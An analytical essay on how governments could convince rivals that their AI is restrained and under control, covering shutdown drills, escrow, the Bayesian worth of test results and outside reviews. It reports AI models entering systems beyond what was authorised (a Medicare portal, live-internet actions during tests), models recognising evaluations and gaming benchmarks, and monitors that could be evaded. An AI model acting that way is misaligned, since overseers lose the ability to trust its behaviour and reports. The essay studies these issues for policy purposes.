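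To model the type-shift problem, Patell and Guest add a probability p that a restrained A becomes aggressive before it gains its advantage. B then expects to lose pV_B by waiting, so it attacks if p is greater than c/V_B, or 25 per cent with these numbers. They say this can undo the tied-hands result. With their payoffs, however, a penalty of 100 would also restrain a newly aggressive government. The problem arises if B was relying on A's good character, or if A's later leaders value domination at more than the penalty.

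### Escrow, foreclosure and smaller steps

The main example of a reducible cost in Patell and Guest's paper is escrow. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. If it got the assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest placing AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Setting the amount would still be hard, because a sum that Congress would accept today might mean little to a country transformed by AI. An aggressive United States might also take the assets back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the adversary at once.

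The punishment could also be automatic. For example, a device could cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. Under a similar rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return if any participant reported a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. However, an adversary could try to trigger an automatic switch with false evidence.

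Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that would make it impossible or nearly impossible for a state to threaten an adversary's survival. Such a guarantee would reassure the adversary completely, but it would be very hard to provide. It would have to verifiably bind every AI system, including secret systems and successors. It would also have to cover technologies that the AI helped to invent, since a new weapon could work without further help from the AI.

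One limited version is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its sensors would have to withstand deception by the owner, who might fake an attack to unlock it, and by an adversary, who might conceal one to keep it locked. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area would be easier to trust because its sensors would only have to detect its location.

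More modest measures could come sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. The US president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations, and the Pentagon could stop using the waivers that let it tell only a handful of legislators about its most secret programmes. None of these would be enough alone, and some could backfire by suggesting that new AI weapons were coming. But Patell and Guest point out that a real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain one, and whether the United States would abuse it. Several weak signals together might therefore be enough to prevent an attack.

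### What carries over from intent to control

Sunk costs fail as signals of intent because a state that is lying about its intent has more to gain from being believed than an honest one, but a state that falsely claims to control its AI may have less to gain. Suppose that being left alone is worth 50 to a state that controls its AI. A second state knows that its own AI has a 30 per cent chance of escaping and causing it damage worth 100, so being left alone is worth only 20 to that state. A sunk cost of 30 would separate the two, because only the first state would still come out ahead. But this works only if the second government knows about the risk and takes it seriously. If it were overconfident, or desperate to win a race, it would value being left alone at 50 and accept the sunk cost too.

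The power-shift problem is less serious for control, because a state can demonstrate control before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful and can incur any penalty for failure immediately. But a version of the problem arises as the AI improves, because operators who can stop this year's system may be unable to stop a much more capable one.

The type-shift problem may be worse for control than for intent. A country changes its leaders every few years, but a company can update its AI model every few weeks, and each update could introduce a fault. New permissions or a new network connection could also make a controllable system uncontrollable. A rival would therefore need new evidence after every important change.

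Escrow can also apply to AI, with the state forfeiting its deposit if its system escapes. If the chance of an escape is 5 per cent for one state and 40 per cent for another, a deposit of 100 would cost the first an expected 5 and the second an expected 40. If reassurance is worth 30 to each, only the first would make the deposit. Deciding when to return the money is simpler for AI, because a neutral country could hold it for as long as the system was running. However, a state that would lose its deposit has a stronger motive to conceal an escape when other countries most need a warning. A better rule might be to take the deposit only if the state fails to report an escape promptly.

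### A witnessed shutdown drill

The main difference between demonstrating control and demonstrating peaceful intent is that a test of control can be harder to pass for a state that lacks it. An aggressive government can behave peacefully for years if it has reason to, but a government that has lost control of its AI cannot make the AI stop just because a witness is watching.

In the opening case, the government could invite its rival's engineers to watch a shutdown drill. Suppose the drill costs 5 in lost computing time and leaked information, and the government must pay a penalty of 100 if the system does not stop. A system under control fails the drill 2 per cent of the time, and a system that is not under control fails it 60 per cent of the time. The expected costs are

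with control: 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7

without control: 5 + 0.60 × 100 = 65

If agreeing to the drill brings a benefit of 50, a state with control gains 43 on average by taking part, and a state without control loses 15. Only a state with control would volunteer, so accepting is evidence of control even before the drill takes place. The difference is larger if the rival gives the benefit only to states that pass. A state with control then gains 42 on average, and one without control loses 45.

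The penalty does not have to be exact. With a benefit of 50 for taking part, only a state with control would risk a penalty between 75 and 2,250. If the penalty were lower, a state without control would also take part, and if it were higher, even a state with control would refuse because of its 2 per cent chance of failure. A rival that threatened to bomb any project that failed might therefore find that no state volunteered. A more useful penalty would be an agreement to keep the system switched off for several months after a failure, which would also reduce the danger that the drill had exposed.

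All of this depends on running the drill on the real system under realistic conditions. The following versions cost the same to hold and bring the same benefit of 50 to any state that takes part:

| Version of the drill | Failure rate with control | Failure rate without control | Expected costs | Who volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system, at a moment the rival chooses | 2% | 60% | 7 and 65 | Only states with control |
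| Real system, after a week's notice and with easy tasks | 2% | 30% | 7 and 35 | Both |
| A harmless substitute | 2% | 2% | 7 and 7 | Both |

The drill would become worth the risk for a state without control if it had about a 26 per cent chance of fooling the witnesses with a harmless substitute, because its overall chance of failure would then fall to 45 per cent.

A realistic shutdown drill would have to interrupt the system during difficult work, with its usual permissions and network connections and no hint that a drill was coming. The witnesses would have to confirm that every copy had stopped, including any that the operators did not know about. If banks or the armed forces depended on the system, an unannounced shutdown would be costly even for a state with perfect control. The drill would also show the rival where the computers were. These burdens raise the cost for both types of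 state, and if the cost rose from 5 to 50, no state would volunteer for a benefit of 50.

The case for the drill also depends on the state knowing whether it has control. A government that put its chance of being in control at only 60 per cent would expect to fail about 25 per cent of the time. Its average loss from the drill would be about 30, and it would still volunteer. If 1,000 governments were in this position and 600 of them had control, 748 would pass, and about 21 per cent of those would lack control. A second drill would reduce that share to 10 per cent if a faulty system were equally likely to fail each time, but in practice the same fault might stay hidden in both drills.

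A larger penalty can give such a government a reason to find out whether its AI would pass the drill. If the penalty were 200, the government would expect to lose about 55 by taking part, so it would stay away unless it could improve its odds. It could do that by rehearsing in private and volunteering only after a success. The rival would then benefit from the private rehearsal even without seeing it.

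Even a perfect shutdown drill would prove only that authorised people could stop the system at that time, not that they could direct, correct or secure it.

### Delays, spending, observers and promises

Postponing the use of an AI system can show that a government is cautious, but it can be a poor signal of control. Suppose six months of use would bring a benefit of 40, and an accident during that time would cause a loss of 200. A state with control has a 2 per cent chance of an accident, an expected loss of 4, so it gives up a net 36 by waiting. A state without control has a 25 per cent chance, an expected loss of 50, so it gains a net 10 by waiting. Waiting is therefore worse for the state with control, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. A rival might also reasonably wonder whether the government has doubts about its system.

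In this example, using the system early would be the better signal, since only the state that controls its AI would expect to benefit. A government that let its AI run its own power grid would show real confidence. But overconfident governments would do the same, and any rule that rewarded them for doing so would increase the risk of an accident.

A company may also delay a release for reasons other than control. *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare before other developers produced models with similar hacking abilities. A foreign government could conclude that the model was powerful and that Anthropic would forgo sales to prevent misuse. It would learn much less about whether Anthropic's staff could stop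 the model, and a company can keep using a model internally while it delays the release.

Spending on safety is a weak signal for a similar reason. Patell and Guest note that developers and governments already want AI models to follow their specifications, so money spent on that goal may show little about restraint. Spending is also ambiguous evidence of control, because a state with a badly behaved system has the greatest need to spend. More generally, Yoder notes that the receiver of a reassurance often can't tell which issue motivated the sender. A large safety budget might reflect concern about an escape, or equally a wish to sell more reliable products.

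A government could make its spending more informative by tying the amount it recovers to test results. Suppose it pays 30 for an international test centre and earns back 28 if its country's systems pass independent tests there, but only 5 if they fail. The net cost is 2 if they pass and 25 if they fail. This turns a sunk cost into a reducible one, but it works only if the government cannot influence the tests.

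Inviting foreign observers can meet Spence's condition if they are free to discover failures of control. Suppose a long visit reveals secrets worth 20, and the host loses 100 if the observers find a serious failure. If their chance of finding one is 5 per cent in a state with control and 50 per cent in a state without it, the expected loss from the visit is 25 for the first state and 70 for the second. With a benefit of 50, only the state with control would invite them. A guided tour is much less informative. If it reveals secrets worth 10 and the chances of finding a failure are 1 and 5 per cent, the expected losses are 11 and 15, so both states would arrange one. Observers who stayed permanently could also notice when an update made the system harder to control, but they would learn more secrets.

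The credibility of a public commitment depends on who would punish the leader for breaking it. Yoder argues that hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a leader for abandoning a promise to cooperate with an adversary, and cites experiments in which such punishment was weak or absent. A promise to control AI is more likely to work, because voters would have their own reasons to be furious if their country's AI escaped. But they would probably be furious even if the government had promised nothing, so the promise might add little to the punishment. A leader who expected to leave office before anything went wrong would risk even less.

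A promise is more informative if it covers events that will happen soon and that outsiders can see. A government could pass a law requiring a monthly shutdown drill, immediate publication of the result, and the suspension of any system that failed. A government that controlled its systems would expect few suspensions. At the failure rates in the earlier example, a government that lacked control would have less than a 7 per cent chance of avoiding a suspension for three months, provided that the drills were realistic and each gave the fault a new chance to appear.

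## How far can safety evidence persuade a rival that cannot check it?

If a government decides that foreign witnesses at a shutdown drill would learn too much, it may send its rival documents instead. The rival's analysts then have to judge how likely the government would be to send the same documents if the AI were not under control.

### What a government could hand over

AI companies already write most of these documents for customers, regulators and the public. Test results record how a system behaved on particular tasks. A company publishes a system card with a new model to describe the tests it ran and the faults it found. Incident reports describe cases where a system did something its operators had not authorised, and an outside review gives another organisation's opinion of the company's evidence.

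Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines such material into an argument. The section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It covers some unreleased models and describes how Anthropic monitors the use of AI inside the company. A government could send a rival a similar report.

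The rival would have to trust that the tested model is the one in use. A company may run many versions of a model, and the version its engineers use may lack safeguards that the public version has. Brundage cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a sign that such claims are hard to verify even for cars. Volkswagen's engines contained software that recognised official tests and reduced pollution only during them.

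The rival would also have to trust that the results are complete, because a state that ran fifty tests could send only the ten that went best. The rival would have to trust, too, that the state is not hiding another system.

Safety evidence that a rival cannot check falls between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. The unravelling result does not apply, because the state could fake the evidence and not just withhold it. Still, inventing thousands of consistent test records takes more work than giving an assurance by telephone, and a single leak could expose the forgery.

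### How much is a passed test worth?

Suppose the rival initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the state controls its AI. The state then reports that its system has passed a test. The pass rates are those of the earlier example, 95 per cent for systems under control and 60 per cent for the rest. If the rival believes the report, Bayes' rule gives its new estimate:

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61

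One pass therefore raises the rival's estimate that the state has control from 50 to about 61 per cent. Suppose instead that the state may run three independent tests and show only one pass. A state without control fails all three only 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so it has a pass to show 93.6 per cent of the time. A state with control almost always has one too, so seeing a pass raises the rival's estimate only to about 52 per cent.

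| What the rival sees | Chance of this if the state has control | Chance of this if it does not | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, from the only test | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| One pass, picked from three tests | 99.99% | 93.6% | 52% |
| All three results: three passes | 85.7% | 21.6% | 80% |
| All three results: two passes, one failure | 13.5% | 43.2% | 24% |
| All three results: one pass, two failures | 0.7% | 28.8% | 2% |
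| One pass, from the only test, but a state without control has an even chance of having swapped in a harmless model | 95% | 77.5% | 55% |

A state that passed all three tests but cannot prove that it has shown every result loses most of the benefit of passing, which could decide whether it is attacked. In the earlier model of the two fears, the rival that mainly feared an accident would attack unless it put the chance of control above about 79 per cent. Of the results in the table, only three passes in a provably complete record would raise its estimate above that threshold, and only slightly.

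Even that record is weaker evidence if the tests all miss the same fault. If 60 per cent of uncontrolled systems had a fault that none of the tests could reveal, and the other 40 per cent always failed, three passes would raise the rival's confidence that the system is controlled to only 59 per cent. That is slightly lower than after one pass, because a controlled system could fail any of the three tests by chance, while one with the hidden fault would pass them all.

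A state that cannot prove its honesty will persuade a rival more by passing a hard test than by passing an easy one and insisting that it hid nothing. If only 20 per cent of uncontrolled systems passed the hard test, a single honest pass would raise the rival's confidence that the system is controlled to 83 per cent. A pass picked from three such tests would still raise it to 67 per cent.

None of this evidence covers a project the rival has not found. If the rival thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a second project exists, and a one-in-two chance that such a project would be out of control, then after the three passes it can be only 70 per cent confident, instead of 80, that all of the state's AI is under control. Even perfect proof about the first project would raise that confidence only to 88 per cent.

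Nobody knows how often controlled and uncontrolled AI systems would really pass safety tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An uncontrolled system that recognised every test and behaved well until it ended would pass as often as a controlled one, so a rival would learn nothing from a pass.

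### What a friendly reviewer could establish

The American research group METR, which assesses the dangers of advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety evidence several times. The two organisations work in the same country and cooperate willingly, so a foreign rival would probably face difficulties at least as great as METR's.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

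Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement would do little to reassure a rival, because a model that is safe only because it is weak provides almost no evidence about a stronger successor.

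Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival who read only the public version would probably overestimate the monitoring. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security, since showing what monitors miss could help someone evade them, but a rival could not tell whether this was the reason or whether the company wanted its monitoring to look better.

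METR has had more access on other occasions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the unredacted report and a draft internal critique of it, examined sample data and interviewed key employees. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by two earlier models was low. It also found that Anthropic's redactions were fairly small and clearly marked, and mostly covered technical details that would have helped competitors.

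By November 2026 the redactions mattered much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to conclude from it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

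The 2025 and November 2026 reviews covered different questions, so they can be compared only loosely. Still, the comparison fits the earlier argument that the most advanced developers have the most to hide. The evidence a reader most needed in November was also the evidence most useful to competitors, including rival states.

An outside reviewer can still reduce the harm that redactions do. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also drew on evidence from Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader who trusts METR can then tell whether the redactions matter to those conclusions without knowing what was redacted.

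### What a hostile reader can take from it

A rival usually cannot ask the developer questions, as METR could. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic how it had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether its training might have put pressure on a model's written reasoning, which could make that reasoning a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Both sides revised their documents in response. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues, and the final version listed three. A foreign intelligence analyst who spotted the same six could not find out which were real faults and which were gaps in the writing.

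Even METR had to take some things on trust. It gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its assessment relied on and asked the company to confirm them. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. This process can catch errors and omissions by a basically honest company, but a rival's main worry is that the other government is dishonest.

A rival may also doubt the reviewer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting,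 where such ties would disqualify an auditor. Officials in Beijing are unlikely to trust METR's independence from an American company more than this American critic does.

But a friendly reviewer's criticism is stronger evidence to a rival than its approval. Suppose the rival believes that METR would approve 98 per cent of systems that are under control and 80 per cent of those that are not. If the rival starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a system is under control, approval raises it only to 55 per cent, while refusal lowers it to 9. A Chinese analyst should therefore give little weight to METR's agreement that the risk was low and much more to its finding that the monitoring was weaker than it looked. Published reviews may thus alarm a rival more easily than they reassure it, which gives governments a reason to discourage them.

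### Who could check on the rival's behalf?

Brundage proposes that neutral auditors confirm particular claims without sharing all the evidence behind them. International inspectors do something similar at chemical factories, where they look for weapons production while protecting trade secrets. Auditors who choose the tests and report every result can show that none were withheld, which would raise the rival's confidence in the example from 52 to 80 per cent if the system passed all three tests. They would still need a way to confirm which model they were testing, because a laboratory could, as Brundage warns, deceive them by choosing which model to show them.

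Government testers already find problems in models that companies have tested themselves. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards. But the Chinese government would hardly regard a British institute as neutral. Testers from a country that neither side counts as an ally might be more acceptable, but few such countries have the necessary experts and computers.

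Brundage also suggests a tit-for-tat exchange, in which each side releases a little information and continues only if the other does the same. A state that split its evidence into five equally sensitive instalments would risk only a fifth of the total loss before finding out that its rival would send nothing back. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan has similarly suggested that the United States and China might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But early instalments are low-risk because they reveal little, and either side can stop before sending the one that would have mattered. Reciprocity also doesn't make the information any more likely to be true.

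Insiders are better placed to expose a lie. Brundage would like a global system that pays people well for reporting false claims that AI is benign, modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for reporting financial fraud. Such claims might include denying the existence of a secret data centre built from black-market chips, or a military's false assurance that a human approves every lethal decision. Ideally, the scheme would rarely pay out, because the expectation of exposure would deter cheating. It would have to avoid rewarding people for leaking dangerous technology, spreading disinformation or creating the misconduct they then reported. Informants, particularly inside armed forces, would also need protection.

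If a reward scheme works, the absence of reports is also evidence that there is no hidden project. If an insider would expose such a project with a probability of 40 per cent each year, the rival that sees a one-in-four chance of one would lower its estimate to 17 per cent after a year without reports and to 11 per cent after two. In a country where informants risk execution, the yearly probability might be only 5 per cent, and two years without reports would lower the estimate only to 23 per cent. An open society can therefore reassure a rival more than a closed one can, even if both are telling the truth.

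### What can a rival find out for itself?

Spies and satellites are most useful for detecting hidden projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, which probably makes such projects fairly visible, though this could change. Intelligence agencies can also spot-check what a state has disclosed. If a rival has stolen a few internal test reports and they match the versions it later receives officially, it has some reason to believe the other reports it receives. The state doesn't know which reports the rival has stolen, so it risks being caught if it alters any report.

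Barnett and Scher consider a world in which states restrain one another through threats of sabotage. They point out that its stability depends on states being able to see into each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and other private groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see in. A state that protected its AI better against theft would therefore have better control of it, but its rival would be less able to see this.

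A rival can also test models that companies have released, using tasks the developer has never seen. If a model's weights are public, the rival can run as many tests as it likes. Because the rival sees every result of its own tests, it need not worry about selective reporting, and it can compare a company's published claims with its own findings. If system cards prove accurate on the points the rival can check, the company's other claims deserve somewhat more belief.

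But the rival would be testing a product, which often has safeguards that the internal version lacks, and the systems it fears most may never go on sale. It would also learn almost nothing about the organisation, because questioning a public chatbot cannot show whether the operators know where every copy is running or how quickly they could shut the copies down.

### When does admitting a failure help?

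People tend to believe a statement that harms the person making it, and some AI companies have made such statements. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes statistics on the country's public health programmes. The model had been researching healthcare costs during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported.

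Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an OpenAI model accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI notified Services Australia 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Albanese announced the breach publicly later that month. He expressed Australia's "extreme concern" in a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Zimmermann, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, but investigators were still examining that claim and OpenAI's published account did not corroborate it (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026).

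An admission like this gives a rival more reason to believe the developer is honest but less reason to believe it has control of its system. Suppose the rival starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer is honest and a 50 per cent chance that it has control. A developer with control has a 30 per cent chance of a serious incident in a year, and one without control has an 80 per cent chance. Honest developers report every incident, while dishonest ones report one in ten. If the developer reports an incident, the rival's estimate of the chance that it is honest rises to 91 per cent, while the estimate that it has control falls to 27 per cent.

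A developer that has admitted one failure gets more credit for its later successes, provided that the rival does not attack in the meantime. Suppose that repairs bring the rival's belief in control back to 50 per cent, and the next year passes without another reported failure. The rival then puts the chance of control at 73 per cent. If it still thought the developer equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the same year would have raised its estimate only to 60 per cent.

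Admitting an incident adds less credibility when the developer could not have kept it secret. If dishonest developers would admit 80 per cent of incidents because the victims were likely to expose them, a report raises belief in the developer's honesty only to 56 per cent. The Medicare disclosure has some of this weakness, because Australia could examine its own servers and OpenAI had reason to expect that it might. A state could also admit a small failure to be believed when it denied a large one, so the rival should treat an admission as showing the least that went wrong.

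Anthropic's disclosures show how an honest account can still be incomplete. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

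A rival reading the July report would have learned of three incidents when there had been four, though no one had been dishonest. Preparation for an outside review uncovered the fourth. So a review can make a state's evidence more accurate even if the rival never sees the transcripts and does not trust the reviewer.

Two parties may agree on the facts and still dispute what they mean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". At the end of August, Anthropic attributed them to poor operational security and to faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A rival would care which explanation was right, because engineers can quickly fix a misconfigured network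 connection, but a model that breaks rules to finish its task may do so again whenever it can.

### Testing the tests

With all these substitutes, the rival still has to guess how often a system that is not under control would pass. Brundage suggests the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a precedent for finding out. American and Soviet scientists tried out methods of monitoring underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment required long negotiations between the two countries' scientists, and it gave both governments evidence about the methods that did not depend on the other's word.

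An AI version could use small models built for the purpose. Each side would secretly plant faults in some of them, such as a tendency to disobey under rare conditions, and the other side's testers would try to identify the faulty ones. If the testers missed 6 of 20 faulty models, both governments could use 30 per cent as a first estimate of how often a faulty system passes. If sound systems still passed 95 per cent of the time, one honest pass would raise a rival's estimate that a system is sound from 50 to 76 per cent, instead of 61.

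Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in a much larger system, so the estimate would probably overstate how well the tests work. Each side would also learn how good the other's testers were, and perhaps how to build a fault they would miss. Brundage thinks armed forces may eventually test one another's AI systems directly, but that this needs stronger foundations and would start with pilot projects on commercial AI. Writing before the 2024 American election, Brundage judged that none of the industry's pre-release testing had come close to the standard required. An experiment with purpose-built models would expose neither side's best systems, so governments could begin it long before they trusted each other enough to open their real systems to inspection.

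## How do people judge a rival's reassurances in experiments?

The calculations so far assume that a rival revises its estimates by Bayes' rule, but old grievances and fixed opinions also affect how real officials read a test report. Political scientists study how people respond to a rival's reassurances mainly through survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. The main studies concern territory, armies and nuclear weapons, and they measure whether people think a rival's intentions are peaceful. None varies the evidence that a rival controls its AI or measures support for attacking a rival's AI project.

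### Does a record of restraint help?

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed 1,028 Americans in March 2018 for *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). Respondents imagined advising their government in a 2025 scenario in which China demands sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses.

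The experiment randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another island chain with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then rated how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region if the United States refused its demand, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also chose a response, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs.

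| Change in the story | Belief that China would hold back if the US gave way (five-point scale) | Belief that China would carry out its threat (five-point scale) | Willingness to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its agreement with Vietnam | +0.34 | No significant effect | −0.29 |

A good record made China's assurance more believable without weakening its threat, and it made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. Military superiority also reduced resistance, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance.

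These effects are modest. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "as likely as not", respondents gave China's assurance an average score of 1.72 when China had a bad record. The average was about 2.06 when China had kept its word to Vietnam for five years, so the average respondent still thought the odds were only about even.

Patell and Guest cite this result in arguing that a reputation for restraint would make American promises about powerful AI more credible. In the experiment, a good record more than offset the distrust that superiority caused. But that superiority was limited to one stretch of sea, and a good record might reassure a rival much less when the superiority comes from an AI that could overturn the world's balance of power.

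### What does a broken promise cost?

Respondents who read that China had broken its agreement also read that it had bullied Vietnam, so they may have been reacting to the bullying. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) separated the two. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a scenario in which either China or Japan announces a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

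Mentioning the broken commitment lowered China's rating by 0.40 and cut the share of people likely to believe it by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell only from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe it fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Takei had expected this gap, because people tend to blame a rival's bad behaviour on its character and an ally's on its circumstances.

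The damage was also narrow. Takei asked whether respondents supported the new policy, would work with the government, and trusted the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a significant loss, and none showed China losing more than Japan.

Takei's experiment shows that a government faces punishment abroad for breaking its word. It leaves open whether the prospect of punishment makes people believe the promise, as a tied-hands signal requires. The evidence on punishment at home is mixed. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) found that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it, but a replication that Takei and Phil Paolino published in 2023 did not find the effect.

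A foreign rival would also have to notice the punishment. In *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, respondents recognised that a foreign leader would suffer at home for backing down. That study concerned threats, and people may judge promises differently.

Takei's respondents were also judging a government that had chosen to build up its forces. If a government sincerely assured others that its AI was under control and the AI then escaped, observers might forgive the government as unlucky. Or they might punish it just as harshly, because they would have no way to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

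### Do hawks discount the same signal?

People seem to believe hostile gestures more easily than friendly ones. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, respondents took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory.

The study calls this a negativity bias, though some of it may be reasonable, since troops that leave a border can return. Bad news about AI can also deserve more weight than good news, as in the earlier example, where one failed safety test outweighed two passes. If bias leads people to give bad news even more weight than it deserves, a state might need a very long run of successful shutdown drills to offset one reported escape.

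In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) studied who believes a costly reassurance, using two survey experiments on the American public set in the context of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their minds. Costly signals therefore pushed opinions further apart, which Kertzer and colleagues attribute to a tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs and dismiss the rest.

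In standard signalling models, a hawk can respond to a rival's concession about as much as a dove does and still remain suspicious. Suppose a dove thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival is peaceful, and a hawk thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Both believe that 80 per cent of peaceful states and 40 per cent of aggressive ones would make a certain concession. When the rival makes it, Bayes' rule raises the dove's estimate by 12 points, to 82 per cent, and the hawk's by 13 points, to 33 per cent.

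Now suppose the hawk believes that aggressive states would make the concession as often as peaceful ones, to buy time. The hawk's estimate stays at 20 per cent, and the gap between the two widens from 50 points to 62, because they disagree about how much the concession would hurt an aggressor. For a signal to work, it must hurt an aggressor more than a peaceful state, and the hawk must believe that it does. Experimenters can prevent this disagreement by telling every player the payoffs, which may be one reason why Yoder and Haynes found strong support in the laboratory for Kydd's model of reassurance.

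In Takei's results, the broken commitment did similar damage among people of different ideologies and with different feelings towards China. Kertzer and colleagues found a difference between hawks and doves, but they studied good news about a rival, not bad news. The two findings could both be right, because hawks and doves may agree on what a broken promise means but disagree on what a concession means. If so, a developer's failures would alarm everyone, while its successes would mainly reassure doves, who would not have attacked anyway.

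### War games about AI

Games can create a kind of pressure that a questionnaire cannot. In RAND's two-hour exercises, players act as senior American officials, discuss an AI crisis under the lead of a simulated national security adviser, and recommend a response as a group. Girven reports that RAND ran 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these crises, in which the players do not know at first who or what is responsible. The players stressed the need to prepare through faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan. The exercise was about handling an emergency, so we can learn little from it about how evidence from a rival would have changed anyone's mind beforehand.

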